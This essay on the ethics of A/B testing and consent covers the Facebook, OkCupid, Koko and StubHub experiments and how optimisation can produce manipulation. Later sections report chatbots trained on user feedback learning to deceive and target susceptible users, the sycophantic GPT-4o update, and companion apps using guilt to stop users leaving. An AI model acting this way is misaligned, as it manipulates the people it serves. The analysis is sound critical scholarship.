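In June 2014 Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the emotion study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They wrote that the study was consistent with Facebook's data policy, which all users accept, "constituting informed consent for this research". A month later, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), by the journal's editor-in-chief, called it a matter of concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

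The experiment ran for one week in January 2012 and involved 689,003 people. Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a negative list. Each time a user in one group opened the news feed, the software had a 10% to 90% chance of leaving out each positive post, depending on the user's ID number. A second group lost negative posts in the same way. Each group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. The missing posts stayed on friends' pages and could appear in the feed at another time.

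When Facebook showed people fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When it showed people fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so the largest effect was about one fewer positive word for every five people. The paper measured word counts, so it can't show how participants felt.

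EPIC's *In re: Facebook*, a case page kept by a privacy campaign group, says that Facebook's data policy did not mention research, testing or analysis at the time of the experiment. Facebook added those words four months later, in May 2012. EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that the company had deceived its users. Facebook replied that it had always asked permission to use people's information to provide and enhance its services. According to Vincent (2014), *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*, the company said, "To suggest we conducted any corporate research without permission is complete fiction."

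The timing matters less than it first seemed, because even the amended policy only listed "research" among the uses of information Facebook received. A user who read the whole policy would still not have learned that Facebook might hide her friends' cheerful posts to see how this affected what she wrote.

The study also had no meaningful outside ethics review, which Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* lists with the lack of consent as the two main causes of the outcry. Guillory and Hancock had both worked on it at Cornell University. Cornell's ethics review board decided that it did not need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had seen only the results. The paper credited both of them with helping to design the research, but Cornell's statement mentioned only "initial discussions", analysis and writing. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's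 Authorship and Review* (2014) compares these statements and reprints an email from Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal. Fiske understood from the authors that the board had approved the study on the ground that Facebook filters feeds all the time, but the board had decided only that the study did not need its review.

Michelle Meyer, whose case for testing appears in the previous section, defended the study in *Nature* with 32 other ethicists, writing that it was controversial but "not an egregious breach of either ethics or law". They argued that nobody gains if companies may study users for profit but get punished for publishing what they find. They may well be right, but this is a reason to think the study was acceptable without informed consent, not evidence that Facebook had obtained it.

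### Why a company might have to ask

A company that runs a test uses its customers to find something out. OkCupid's co-founder Christian Rudder acknowledged this in the radio interview *It's Not OK Cupid* (Zwillich and Rudder, 2014), saying that the few people in each test "bear a sort of cost" so that the site works well for all its users. Many people would gladly accept this, as volunteers in drug trials do, but under the principle of respect for persons, that decision is theirs. On this view, even a harmless test can wrong someone, just as it is wrong to borrow a neighbour's bicycle without asking, even if you return it undamaged.

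Taken strictly, the argument is too broad, because it would require a grocer to get customers' consent before moving the bread to see whether it sells better. It also risks the A/B illusion, where people demand consent for a test but not for the same change made for everyone. The argument is convincing only for tests that affect something customers have a claim over, such as their money, their mood or the truth of what the company tells them. Most tests of layout and wording affect none of these.

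Companies object that the risk is often too small to bother people about. Felten agrees that nobody needs to consent to a test of two shades of blue. At the other extreme, a test of whether a website can incite ethnic violence would be wrong even if every participant agreed, because other people would get hurt. Between these extremes, Felten argues that the need for consent rises with the risk. Implied consent is enough for milder tests, but as the risk goes up, more of the users must know about the test and be free to leave. A high-risk test needs explicit consent to that specific test.

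This leaves open who rates the risk, and against what baseline. By Fiske's account, Facebook's filtering counted as part of users' everyday experience, but Facebook had designed that experience. By this standard, the more a company already interferes with what people see, the more it would be allowed to interfere. A small average effect can also hide a few serious ones. Suppose one person in 10,000 was in such a bad state that a gloomier feed could do real damage. That would be about 15 of the roughly 155,000 people who saw fewer positive posts and wrote something that week, and the paper's averages would look the same with or without them.

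Asking for consent can also spoil the result. If Facebook had told people that it was hiding happy posts to see whether they became sadder, they would have watched what they wrote. But a company can ask people to join a test without telling them exactly what will change, as drug trials with placebos do. People who build software seem to hold a similar view. *Notifying and Involving Users in Experimentation*, by Yaman, Fagerholm and colleagues, surveyed 130 employees of four software companies operating in Finland. The typical respondent thought it was fine to keep some details of an experiment from users but wrong to deceive them, even if the results depended on the deception.

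The last common objection is consent fatigue. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, the blog post that revealed OkCupid's tests, Rudder (2014) said that anyone who uses the internet is in hundreds of experiments at any given time. If each one came with a request, people would learn to click "agree" without reading, as they do with cookie banners, and their consent would mean as little as it does now. That is a good reason not to ask for consent to trivial tests, such as which shade of blue to use. But a startup that runs three tests a month might have only one a year that affects customers' money or health, and asking for consent once a year would not tire them.

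Asking for consent makes experiments harder to run, especially for small firms. The shop in the first section's example needed 30,400 users per group to detect a half-point change in its purchase rate. If one visitor in five agrees to take part, it has to ask 304,000 people, and the result may hold only for the sort of person who says yes. Some startups would have to give up the test, which is a real loss, but a shortage of volunteers doesn't entitle them to experiment on people who haven't agreed.

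### OkCupid's false scores

OkCupid shows each pair of users a match percentage, its estimate of how compatible they are. The company worried that people might be getting on only because the site had told them they would. So it took pairs with a real score of 30% and showed them 90%. Later it told good matches that they were bad ones. It counted how many people sent a first message and how many exchanges reached four messages, its measure of a real conversation.

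Poorly matched users who saw a high compatibility score wrote to each other more often, and more of them kept talking. Conversations were most likely between pairs who were a good match and were told so. But Rudder concluded that if users could have only one of the two, "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth".

Fortune's *OkCupid we experiment on users too* (2014) objected that the site had lied about the very thing it promised to do. Rudder's best answer, given in the interview, was that OkCupid had misled a small number of people, but if it never tested the score, it might be misleading millions. That is a serious reason to test. His other defence, that the false scores were one end of a continuum of experiments the site runs all the time, is much less persuasive. Felten compares this kind of defence to arguing that a chef may cut up whatever he likes because he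 cuts things up every day.

Terms of service could not have provided informed consent for this test even if everyone had read them. A user relies on the score because she believes it is the site's honest estimate. A clause allowing "research" doesn't tell her that the score may be the opposite of that estimate.

OkCupid could also have tested its match score without showing anyone a false one. It could have hidden the score from a random group of users and checked whether the good matches among them still talked more than the bad ones. If they did, suggestion alone could not explain why people with high match scores talked more. The company would not have learned how strongly a false score influences people, but it didn't need to know that to run a dating site.

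Rudder wrote in his post that the company told users the correct percentages after the experiment. In the interview, he said that the notice went to every user who had sent a message under a false score. If it went only to those users, it missed the people with the most reason to complain. For example, a user who didn't write to someone who suited her because she saw a 30% score would not have learned that the real figure was 90%.

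### Koko and people asking for help

Koko is a small, free service where people describe a problem anonymously and strangers write back with encouragement. In October 2022 it let these helpers use GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, to draft their replies. A helper could send the draft, edit it or discard it. The test involved about 4,000 people and about 30,000 messages.

Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, described the results on Twitter in January 2023. Recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages higher than messages people wrote alone, and response times had halved. But he added that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine ...". Most readers took this to mean that Koko hadn't told its users about the AI. Morris then said they had misunderstood. In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, he said that "people" meant himself and his team, that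 users had been told about the AI when they joined, and that each message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

The helpers clearly knew, since they had to choose the draft. It is less clear what the recipients understood. In *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, Edwards quotes the welcome text on Koko's server, which promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you". The article also says that users first met a Koko bot when it asked them multiple-choice questions and passed their problem on. Someone could easily have thought the note referred to that bot, without guessing that software had composed the kind words above it. The note also arrived with the reply, so recipients saw it too late to refuse.

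Morris gave several reasons why Koko did not need informed consent. He told critics on Twitter that the test was exempt because he didn't plan to publish the results. According to *Discord's Kokobot triggers an ethics controversy*, he also said that participants had opted in, that they were anonymous and that a person checked each message before it was sent. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* reports another reason, that users had signed the standard user agreement.

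A later section covers when US research law requires consent. As ethical arguments, these reasons vary in strength. A bad reply hurts the person who reads it whether or not anyone publishes the data. Anonymity protects that person's privacy but doesn't prevent distress. The human check reduced the risk, though the reviewer was another user rather than a counsellor. Opting in would be the strongest reason if recipients had known what they were opting into, but that is disputed.

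John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told Gizmodo that people seeking this kind of help are vulnerable and that a company trying something untested on them should "overly disclose" what it is doing. In the same article about hidden use of ChatGPT, the medical ethicist Art Caplan called the test highly unethical if it went ahead without users' knowledge or consent. Most of the two million people who have used Koko are adolescents, according to New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), so a line in the sign-up text is even weaker evidence that users understood what they were agreeing to.

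Before passing on someone's problem, Koko could have asked whether helpers might use AI to reply, and sent it to helpers writing unaided if the person said no. Answering would have taken one tap. Asking might have lowered the ratings, since Morris himself found simulated empathy "weird, empty". But if a message comforts people only while they don't know who wrote it, they have more reason to want to know. The ratings were also weak evidence that AI improved the messages, because helpers chose when to use it and may have written alone when the problems were harder.

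### What users say they want

Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, asked 499 American users of Facebook, X or Reddit how much nine features of a study affected their concern about academic research on social media. Participants' awareness of the study ranked highest, with 38.3% of respondents calling it extremely important. The type of data was next at 21.2%, and the length of data collection was last at 11.2%.

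*Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub's later letter to *Nature*, describes this as nearly 40% of users valuing transparency most. That slightly overstates the finding, because respondents rated each feature separately and could call several extremely important. More than 60% did not give awareness the top rating. Respondents also tended to find four real experiments somewhat acceptable after reading short descriptions of them. The questions were about academics, and people may expect less of a shop testing its checkout page, or may trust it less.

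The survey is more useful as evidence of what people know about these experiments. About half the respondents (51.8%) thought that academics had sent users private messages as part of an experiment, and 42.9% thought that academics had posted publicly on users' profiles. Researchers had done both. Implied consent requires people to know what kinds of experiment they may be in, and roughly half the respondents did not know that these kinds took place.

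*Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) analysed 2,790 comments under 20 news articles about the Facebook study. Some commenters had not known that Facebook ran experiments, while others were surprised that anyone had not known. In a *Guardian* poll that the paper cites, 61% of respondents said that the study had come as a surprise, though the figure is rough because readers chose whether to answer. Many commenters asked whether their own feed had been part of the test, and they had no way to find out.

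Most of the software employees surveyed by Yaman and colleagues believed that users would like to take part in experiments. If they are right, companies risk little by asking users for consent.

### Substitutes for full consent

A general notice is the easiest substitute for informed consent. At signup, the company tells customers in a sentence or two, outside the terms, that it often shows people different versions of the product to see which works better. Felten contrasts informing users with "notification theater", in which the information was available to anyone who went looking. A startup can check which of these it has by asking ten customers what they think it does. A notice removes the surprise, but customers who object still have no choice except to leave.

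An opt-out lets a customer turn off experiments in her settings and stay on the existing version until the company changes it for everyone. Yaman and colleagues note that companies may object to the cost of letting people withdraw and have their data erased. Erasing data can be hard, but leaving someone out of future tests is usually simple, because the software that assigns users to versions only has to skip her. An opt-out helps only those who know about it, so it needs a notice that people will see. If few people use it, the company should not conclude that everyone else has agreed.

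A firm can come closer to real consent by inviting customers to join a standing panel, telling them what sort of tests to expect and letting them leave whenever they like. Panels suit risky features, for which explicit agreement matters most. But volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, who forgive faults and find buttons that confuse other customers. A startup with 2,000 users might recruit 100 of them, which is enough to discover that a page is broken but far too few for an A/B test of purchase rates.

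Debriefing, or telling people about an experiment afterwards, can't give them back the choice of whether to take part. It can let them repair the damage, for example by writing to the person with the false 30%, and decide whether to stay. In the Finnish survey, 68% of managers disagreed that a company may involve users without their knowledge as long as it tells them later. The duty to debrief may do more good before the test than after it, because a founder who feels uncomfortable drafting the message has reason to question the experiment.

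Felten proposes asking a sample of users whether they would consent. Companies that skip consent tend to assume that nearly everyone would have said yes, and a survey can easily check this. The company describes the planned test to a random group of users, asks whether they would take part, and then runs the test on different people so that the question can't affect their behaviour. Felten suggests 95% agreement as a possible standard, but a study the size of Facebook's could then still include more than 34,000 people who would have refused. The company would know roughly how many people would refuse but not which ones, and the sampled users can't consent on their behalf.

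Asking users whether they would agree to an experiment suits small firms because the sample can be small. If 59 randomly chosen users all say yes, the firm can be 95% confident that at least 95% of its users would agree, because a lower rate would produce 59 yeses less than one time in twenty. If one user refuses, the firm needs to have asked 93 for the same confidence. It must also follow up with users who don't reply, since they may be the ones who would object. This question differs from the one Uri Simonsohn suggests, whether each version would be acceptable if everyone got it, because a customer might accept both versions of a page and still not want to be in the experiment.

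What can substitute for informed consent depends on the test. A notice and an opt-out are enough for a new layout. For a test that affects what people pay, a firm could add the sample and a message afterwards. None of these substitutes would have been enough for Koko, because the people it tested on were in distress and it could easily have asked each of them for consent.

### When nobody can describe the test in advance

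All of these methods of obtaining consent depend on someone being able to describe the test in advance, and when AI writes the versions, often nobody can. If software creates a page after a customer signs up, the terms she accepted could not have described it. This is worse than the problem of unread terms, because even reading them in full would not tell her what the test will be. Asking for consent to each version is impractical, since a tool that produces 20 versions a week makes more than 1,000 a year, and a chatbot may never write the same reply twice.

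Medical researchers face a similar problem when hospitals store blood and tissue for studies that nobody has thought of yet. Many hospitals ask donors for broad consent, in which the donor agrees to a range of future research and a committee checks that each later study falls within it.

A company could do something similar by asking users to consent to limits on its experiments. A language-learning startup might tell new users that software will try out different wording, lesson orders and reminders on them. It would promise never to vary their price, tell them anything false, send more than one reminder a day or use their written exercises to decide what to sell them. It would also let them turn the experiments off. This is less than informed consent, because users know what won't happen to them but not what will. Still, they can understand the terms in a minute, and the limits rule out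 things they care about.

Limits on AI-driven experiments have to describe what reaches the user rather than what somebody intended. A list of the parts of the product that may change would not have stopped Facebook's study, which changed only which posts appeared, as the news feed always does. A promise not to run tests aimed at people's moods would have stopped it, because the researchers had that aim. But software that selects posts to increase viewing time might show more gloomy ones because they hold people's attention longer, without anyone having aimed at moods. "We will not filter your friends' posts by how happy they sound" is closer to what the company needs, though it would still have to check whether the software was producing the same result in another way.

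Software also pushes rules to their limits, which employees mostly don't. If a cancel link must be visible, and paler links lose fewer subscribers, a system that tries hundreds of versions will tend to end up with the palest grey the rule allows. Customers who agree to a range of versions should expect to get the ones that earn the most. The company should therefore ask whether customers would accept the worst version its limits allow. It can build that version, show it to the 59 people in its sample and tighten the limits if any of them object.

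The promise is useful only if the firm can keep it. A program can check some limits before a page goes live, such as the price or the number of reminders. For others, such as not telling customers anything false, a person has to read at least a sample of what the software writes. The firm also has to store every version and record who saw it. It can then notify the people affected if a version breaks a limit, and tell customers who ask whether they were in a test, which Facebook's users never found out.

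## When optimising a product becomes manipulating its users

A company can have its customers' consent to experiment and still wrong them with the version it adopts. Suppose an online shop lets software redesign its checkout page. One version adds a countdown timer reading "Offer ends in 10 minutes". Sales rise, so the software keeps it. But the offer never ends, and the timer restarts whenever someone reloads the page. No employee asked for a timer, and nobody at the shop has thought about why it works. Most people would probably call this manipulation, but it is harder to say what makes it manipulation and who is responsible.

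Real shops use such timers. The attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued the ticket marketplace StubHub in August 2024 over practices that included countdown timers, according to Deceptive Design, a website about manipulative interfaces.

### Persuasion, coercion and deception

A shop persuades a customer when it tells her that a coat is waterproof and she buys it because she wants to stay dry. It has given her a reason, and she can see what it is trying to do. Coercion leaves someone only one acceptable option, as when an app locks a user's family photos until she renews her subscription. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that coercion does not damage a person's ability to decide. The user can still reason correctly that she has to pay, whereas manipulation would interfere with her reasoning.

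Deception means trying to make someone believe something you think is false. Carroll and colleagues treat it as one kind of manipulation, because people can also manipulate with the truth. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell him about real recent crashes. By this definition, the shop's timer misleads customers but does not quite deceive them, since nobody at the shop was trying to make them believe anything.

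A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel, and a refusal button labelled "No, I like paying full price". Designers usually create these by hand to exploit known biases, but software that tests enough versions can find the same designs on its own.

Not all influence that falls between persuasion and coercion is manipulation. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) gives the examples of graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Both influence people without giving them new facts, but few would call either manipulative.

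### Three accounts and one timer

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using digital tools to covertly influence someone's decisions by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They count an influence as covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Manipulation can cost people money, but Susser and colleagues worry more about the damage to autonomy, people's ability to govern their own choices.

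The customer can see the timer and probably knows it is there to hurry her, but she can't see that the deadline is false or that the software kept the timer because it works on people like her. The timer is therefore manipulative if manipulation only requires hiding how an influence works, but perhaps not if the influence itself must be hidden. A suspicious customer could also discover the trick by reloading the page. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation is sometimes overt. People notice nagging and guilt trips at once, for example, and still call them manipulative.

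Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of the ideals that govern people's thinking. These ideals are that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the decision, and feelings should fit the situation. The false timer gives the customer a false belief and makes her hurry for no reason. An accurate timer might be acceptable, because a real deadline is relevant to her decision. But even an accurate timer can manipulate her if it draws far more attention than the discount deserves, for example by filling half the screen for a $2 discount on a $900 purchase.

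In this version, though, the ideals are the manipulator's, and the manipulator wants the customer to go wrong. The shop's software has no ideals, and nobody at the shop wanted to mislead her. Other philosophers judge the customer's state of mind by objective standards, which avoids part of the problem, but one of them, Jason Hanna, still describes manipulation as intentional. Noggle's more recent "Mistake Account" (2025) extends the theory to cover pressure by treating weakness of will as another kind of mistake. A timer would then also manipulate a customer if it made her buy something against her better judgement.

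In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk looks instead at why the influencer chose the method. A persuader wants people to act because they see good reasons to, while a manipulator uses whatever works and doesn't care whether it helps people see their reasons. Klenk at first called this carelessness, but *Rethinking Manipulation* later replaced the word with "indifference", because "careless" wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy.

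The test in Klenk's account is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not helped people see their reasons. The shop's software kept the timer because sales rose, and would have kept it whether the deadline was true or false. On this account the timer is manipulative, even though nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

Unfortunately, the same is true of everything else the software keeps. Suppose another version adds accurate delivery dates, which customers find useful, and sales rise. The software would have kept the dates even if they had been wrong, as long as they increased sales. Klenk accepts such verdicts. *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about it. Klenk counts this as manipulation, and adds that manipulation is not always wrong. That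 keeps the account consistent, but a founder who learns that every winning version is manipulative still doesn't know which ones to remove.

The accounts are more useful together. Noggle's helps to identify pages that leave customers with false beliefs, misplaced attention or feelings that don't fit the situation, while Klenk's identifies a bad way of choosing pages. The remedy is to add a check that rejects a version if it sells for the wrong reasons, so that a shop would drop the false timer and keep the delivery dates. Susser and colleagues' account explains why customers can't be expected to do this checking themselves.

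### How testing produces manipulation without a manipulator

Manipulation can begin when a language model writes the versions of a sales page to be tested. The model has learned from text that people wrote, including false deadlines and buttons designed to make customers feel guilty, so some of its suggestions will resemble these tactics. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of imitation the simplest way for manipulation to arise in language models.

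Next, the shop shows the versions to customers and counts purchases. A page can raise purchases by helping people understand the product, or by making them think that an offer is about to end. Carroll and colleagues represent such routes with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from a system's action, through its effects on the world, to the quantity the system is meant to increase. If a route runs through a person's beliefs, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs. Here both routes end in a purchase, so the shop can't tell them apart by counting purchases.

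The software then keeps the versions that raise sales. In an invented example, it writes 1,000 versions, of which 50 exploit customers in some way and 950 are honest. Half of the exploitative versions raise sales but only a tenth of the honest ones do, so the winners are 25 exploitative versions and 95 honest ones. Exploitative versions were 5% of the original batch but are 21% of the winners. If the software models each new batch on the previous winners, their share of the winners rises to 57% in the second round and 87% in the third. The share grows whenever exploitative versions succeed more often than honest ones, and falls towards zero if honest versions succeed more often.

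Finally, the shop gives the winning version to everyone. An employee may check that sales went up and that the page loads properly. Everyone involved can truthfully say they only wanted a better page.

### Whether manipulation needs intent

One could object that manipulation requires a manipulator, and that without one a page is merely bad. Carroll and colleagues take this objection seriously. They describe four things a definition of manipulation might include (an incentive to influence people, intent, covertness and harm) and find difficulties with each.

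The argument for requiring intent is that software does many things by accident. A system still trying out options at random may show one customer a misleading page and never do so again, and "manipulation" seems too strong a word for that. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly uses intent to separate chance behaviour from a systematic pattern. The argument against is that researchers don't agree on how to measure intent in software, so a definition based on it would be hard to apply.

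Carroll and colleagues propose a notion of intent that does not require a mind. A system intends a behaviour if it makes sense to describe the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects its objective. One way to check for this is to change the behaviour's consequences and see whether the behaviour changes too. If the shop's software would drop the timer as soon as it stopped raising sales, the timer is there because it raises sales. A program that only keeps the best-performing versions hardly plans anything, but it passes this check, and the customer is no better off because it doesn't plan.

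The people who run such programs don't need to have planned any manipulation either. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulators can be unaware that they are manipulating, if they are pursuing some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. That describes the shop's owner quite well, since the owner chose the metric, let the software try anything, and did not look at what won. Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for the safety of their systems, even when the systems act unpredictably. An owner may have some excuse the first time a false timer appears, but not if the timer is still there after a customer has complained.

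### StubHub's late fees

In *Price Salience and Product Choice*, Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed an experiment at StubHub and found that a company can earn a great deal from this sort of design. Before the experiment, the site included fees in its ticket prices from the first page. For about ten days in August 2015, it showed half of its US visitors the ticket price alone and added its fee, roughly 15%, at checkout. The experiment included several million people.

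Visitors who saw the fee late spent 20.64% more on average and were 14.1% more likely to buy a ticket. Those who bought also chose more expensive tickets, spending 5.42% more than buyers in the other group.

StubHub's click records suggest why. People who saw the lower prices were 19% more likely to select a ticket. They were 45% less likely to complete the purchase once they saw the fee at checkout, but so many more had reached checkout that total sales still rose. Fewer than a quarter went back to look for something cheaper. Those who did had to work out the fee on each new ticket themselves or click through to checkout again.

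Even people with at least ten earlier visits spent 15% more when the fee was shown late. After the experiment, StubHub switched the whole site to showing fees late. Over the next three months, buyers who had already experienced this spent about as much as buyers who were new to it, so the experienced buyers do not seem to have learned to allow for the fee.

StubHub's buyers compared tickets and picked one using prices that were too low. StubHub could say that it hid nothing, because every buyer saw the full price before paying. But on Noggle's account, the design still made them fall short while they were choosing. Unlike the imaginary shop, StubHub chose its design deliberately.

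Buyers who had seen the fee late were 3.29% less likely to abandon StubHub over the following year. Blake and colleagues advise caution in interpreting this result, because people who buy a ticket also learn whether the site is fast and reliable. Among people who had logged in before the experiment, the difference was only 0.65% and could have been due to chance. Either way, a company that relied on customer retention to detect harm would have found no sign of it.

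An earlier experiment points in the same direction. In 2012, when StubHub normally revealed its fees late in the purchase, it showed full prices upfront for 33 of 99 soccer matches. People were about 12% less likely to buy tickets to those matches, though with so few matches the result falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

Even a fairly small firm could detect an effect as large as the one in 2015. If 5% of visitors buy, the rule of thumb in the first section gives about 15,000 visitors per group to detect a 14.1% increase in the purchase rate, and about 340,000 per group to detect a 3% increase from a clearer product description. Small firms can only detect large effects, so if hiding a cost increases purchases more than improving the product does, their test results will lead them to hide the cost.

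### Chatbots that learn from approval

A chatbot trained on user ratings can learn to manipulate users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward, in this case positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to get that feedback through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

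Such targeting is hard to notice. If 2% of a chatbot's users are susceptible, an employee who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations, each with a different user, has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one, the employee would have to read about 150. A startup that reads a handful of conversations before each release would probably conclude that its chatbot is fine.

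The 2024 experiment involved no real customers, but there has since been evidence from real people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden incentives caused measurable, short-term changes in people's beliefs during everyday conversations about advice. That work examines how easily chatbots can influence people, but doesn't address whether ordinary training teaches them to do it. OpenAI accidentally came closer to answering that question.

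On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, such as rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

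Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations gave generally good results, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, mostly in its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the pre-release evaluations did not measure it. OpenAI chose to go with the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

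The A/B test was designed to measure whether people liked the model, and they did. But OpenAI had trained the model on people's ratings and then judged it by the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well whether or not its answers were any good. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

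Klenk's account fits this case well. Telling a user that her business plan is brilliant can win her approval whether the plan is good or bad, so her approval does not show that she has learned anything about it. OpenAI did not want this result, and its published principles for model behaviour discourage sycophancy.

OpenAI has promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. A startup can easily do the same. If the person who has spent the most time with a new version says that something feels wrong, the founder can delay the release for a week to find out why.

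### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

AI companion apps offer users a friend or partner to talk to, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

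In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used emotional appeals to keep the user from leaving. Some made the user feel guilty, and others hinted that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. It focuses on mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Software wrote the users' messages, so the audit can't show how often real users receive such replies.

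To test whether the tactics work, the researchers asked 1,161 adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When it replied, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. When its reply described grabbing the user by the arm and saying, "No, you're not going", they stayed for 63 seconds.

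The researchers linked the extra messages people sent after a manipulative reply to curiosity and anger, but found no link with enjoyment. They also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after such a reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, those who were told "one more thing" were more curious than those who received an ordinary goodbye, but did not expect to enjoy carrying on any more than they did. Average expected enjoyment was between 55 and 58 points out of 100 in every group.

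An extra minute or so of chatting is a small harm. The participants were also in a paid study and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been less eager to leave than someone who had to be elsewhere. But a company that measured success by the number of messages would have recorded a more than tenfold improvement, even though participants didn't enjoy the chat any more.

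In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The arm-grabbing reply raised the average rating from 46 to 74 out of 100. "One more thing" did not raise it, although people saw it as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye. So a company that measured both messages and cancellations would probably drop the arm-grabbing reply and keep "One more thing". Adding a second metric can still leave in place the forms of manipulation that users tolerate or don't notice.

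De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether developers wrote these tactics into the apps or whether the tactics emerged during training. A startup that builds a companion on another company's model could therefore be using them without anyone deciding to. It can check in an afternoon by saying goodbye to its own product 50 times. If one reply in ten is manipulative, the chance of seeing none is about one in 200.

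### The case for optimisation

Much optimisation is not manipulative. If a test shows that people give up on a form with 14 fields, the company can remove the ones it doesn't need, and both sides gain. In *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2024) describes using customer data to tailor offers as often a "win-win", because sellers stop pushing products that nobody wants and customers see things they would like to buy. Tests can also expose annoying designs. A manager who likes pop-ups may give them up after seeing how many visitors they drive away.

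People sometimes want a product to influence them. Someone who downloads a language-learning app may hope it will nag her into practising. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises. The software would be useless if it did not change what students believe, and students can meaningfully consent to that change.

A company can't avoid influencing its customers, because every page must have some design, but this does not excuse every kind of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a crowded subway train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

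A more serious defence is what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices are evidence of what they want. If customers buy more from one page than another, that page may well serve them better, and a critic who disagrees may just be substituting her own tastes for theirs. Choices are good evidence when people know what they are choosing and can easily choose something else.

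StubHub's experiment shows the limits of this defence. Random assignment made the two groups of visitors alike, yet one group bought more, so the purchases can't accurately reflect what both groups wanted. The visitors who saw full prices upfront had better information when choosing, so their choices are the better guide. If showing fees late put off nobody who would otherwise have bought, about one in eight buyers who saw the fees late bought a ticket they would have passed up if they had seen the full price from the start.

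Manipulation can also benefit people. A savings app might show its users a made-up deadline to get them to open a pension, and many could be better off for it. Few philosophers think this makes manipulation acceptable in itself, since it still interferes with people's control over their own decisions. The benefit may sometimes outweigh that wrong, but if an honest reminder would work nearly as well, the app should use the reminder.

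### Metrics that separate benefit from exploitation

Sales and viewing time can rise either because a product has improved or because it exploits people. To tell the difference, a company has to measure something that exploitation makes worse.

Refunds are a good measure for the countdown timer, because people who bought in a hurry can change their minds at home. They are simple to count, but they measure regret only if customers can get them easily, since making returns more difficult also reduces refunds.

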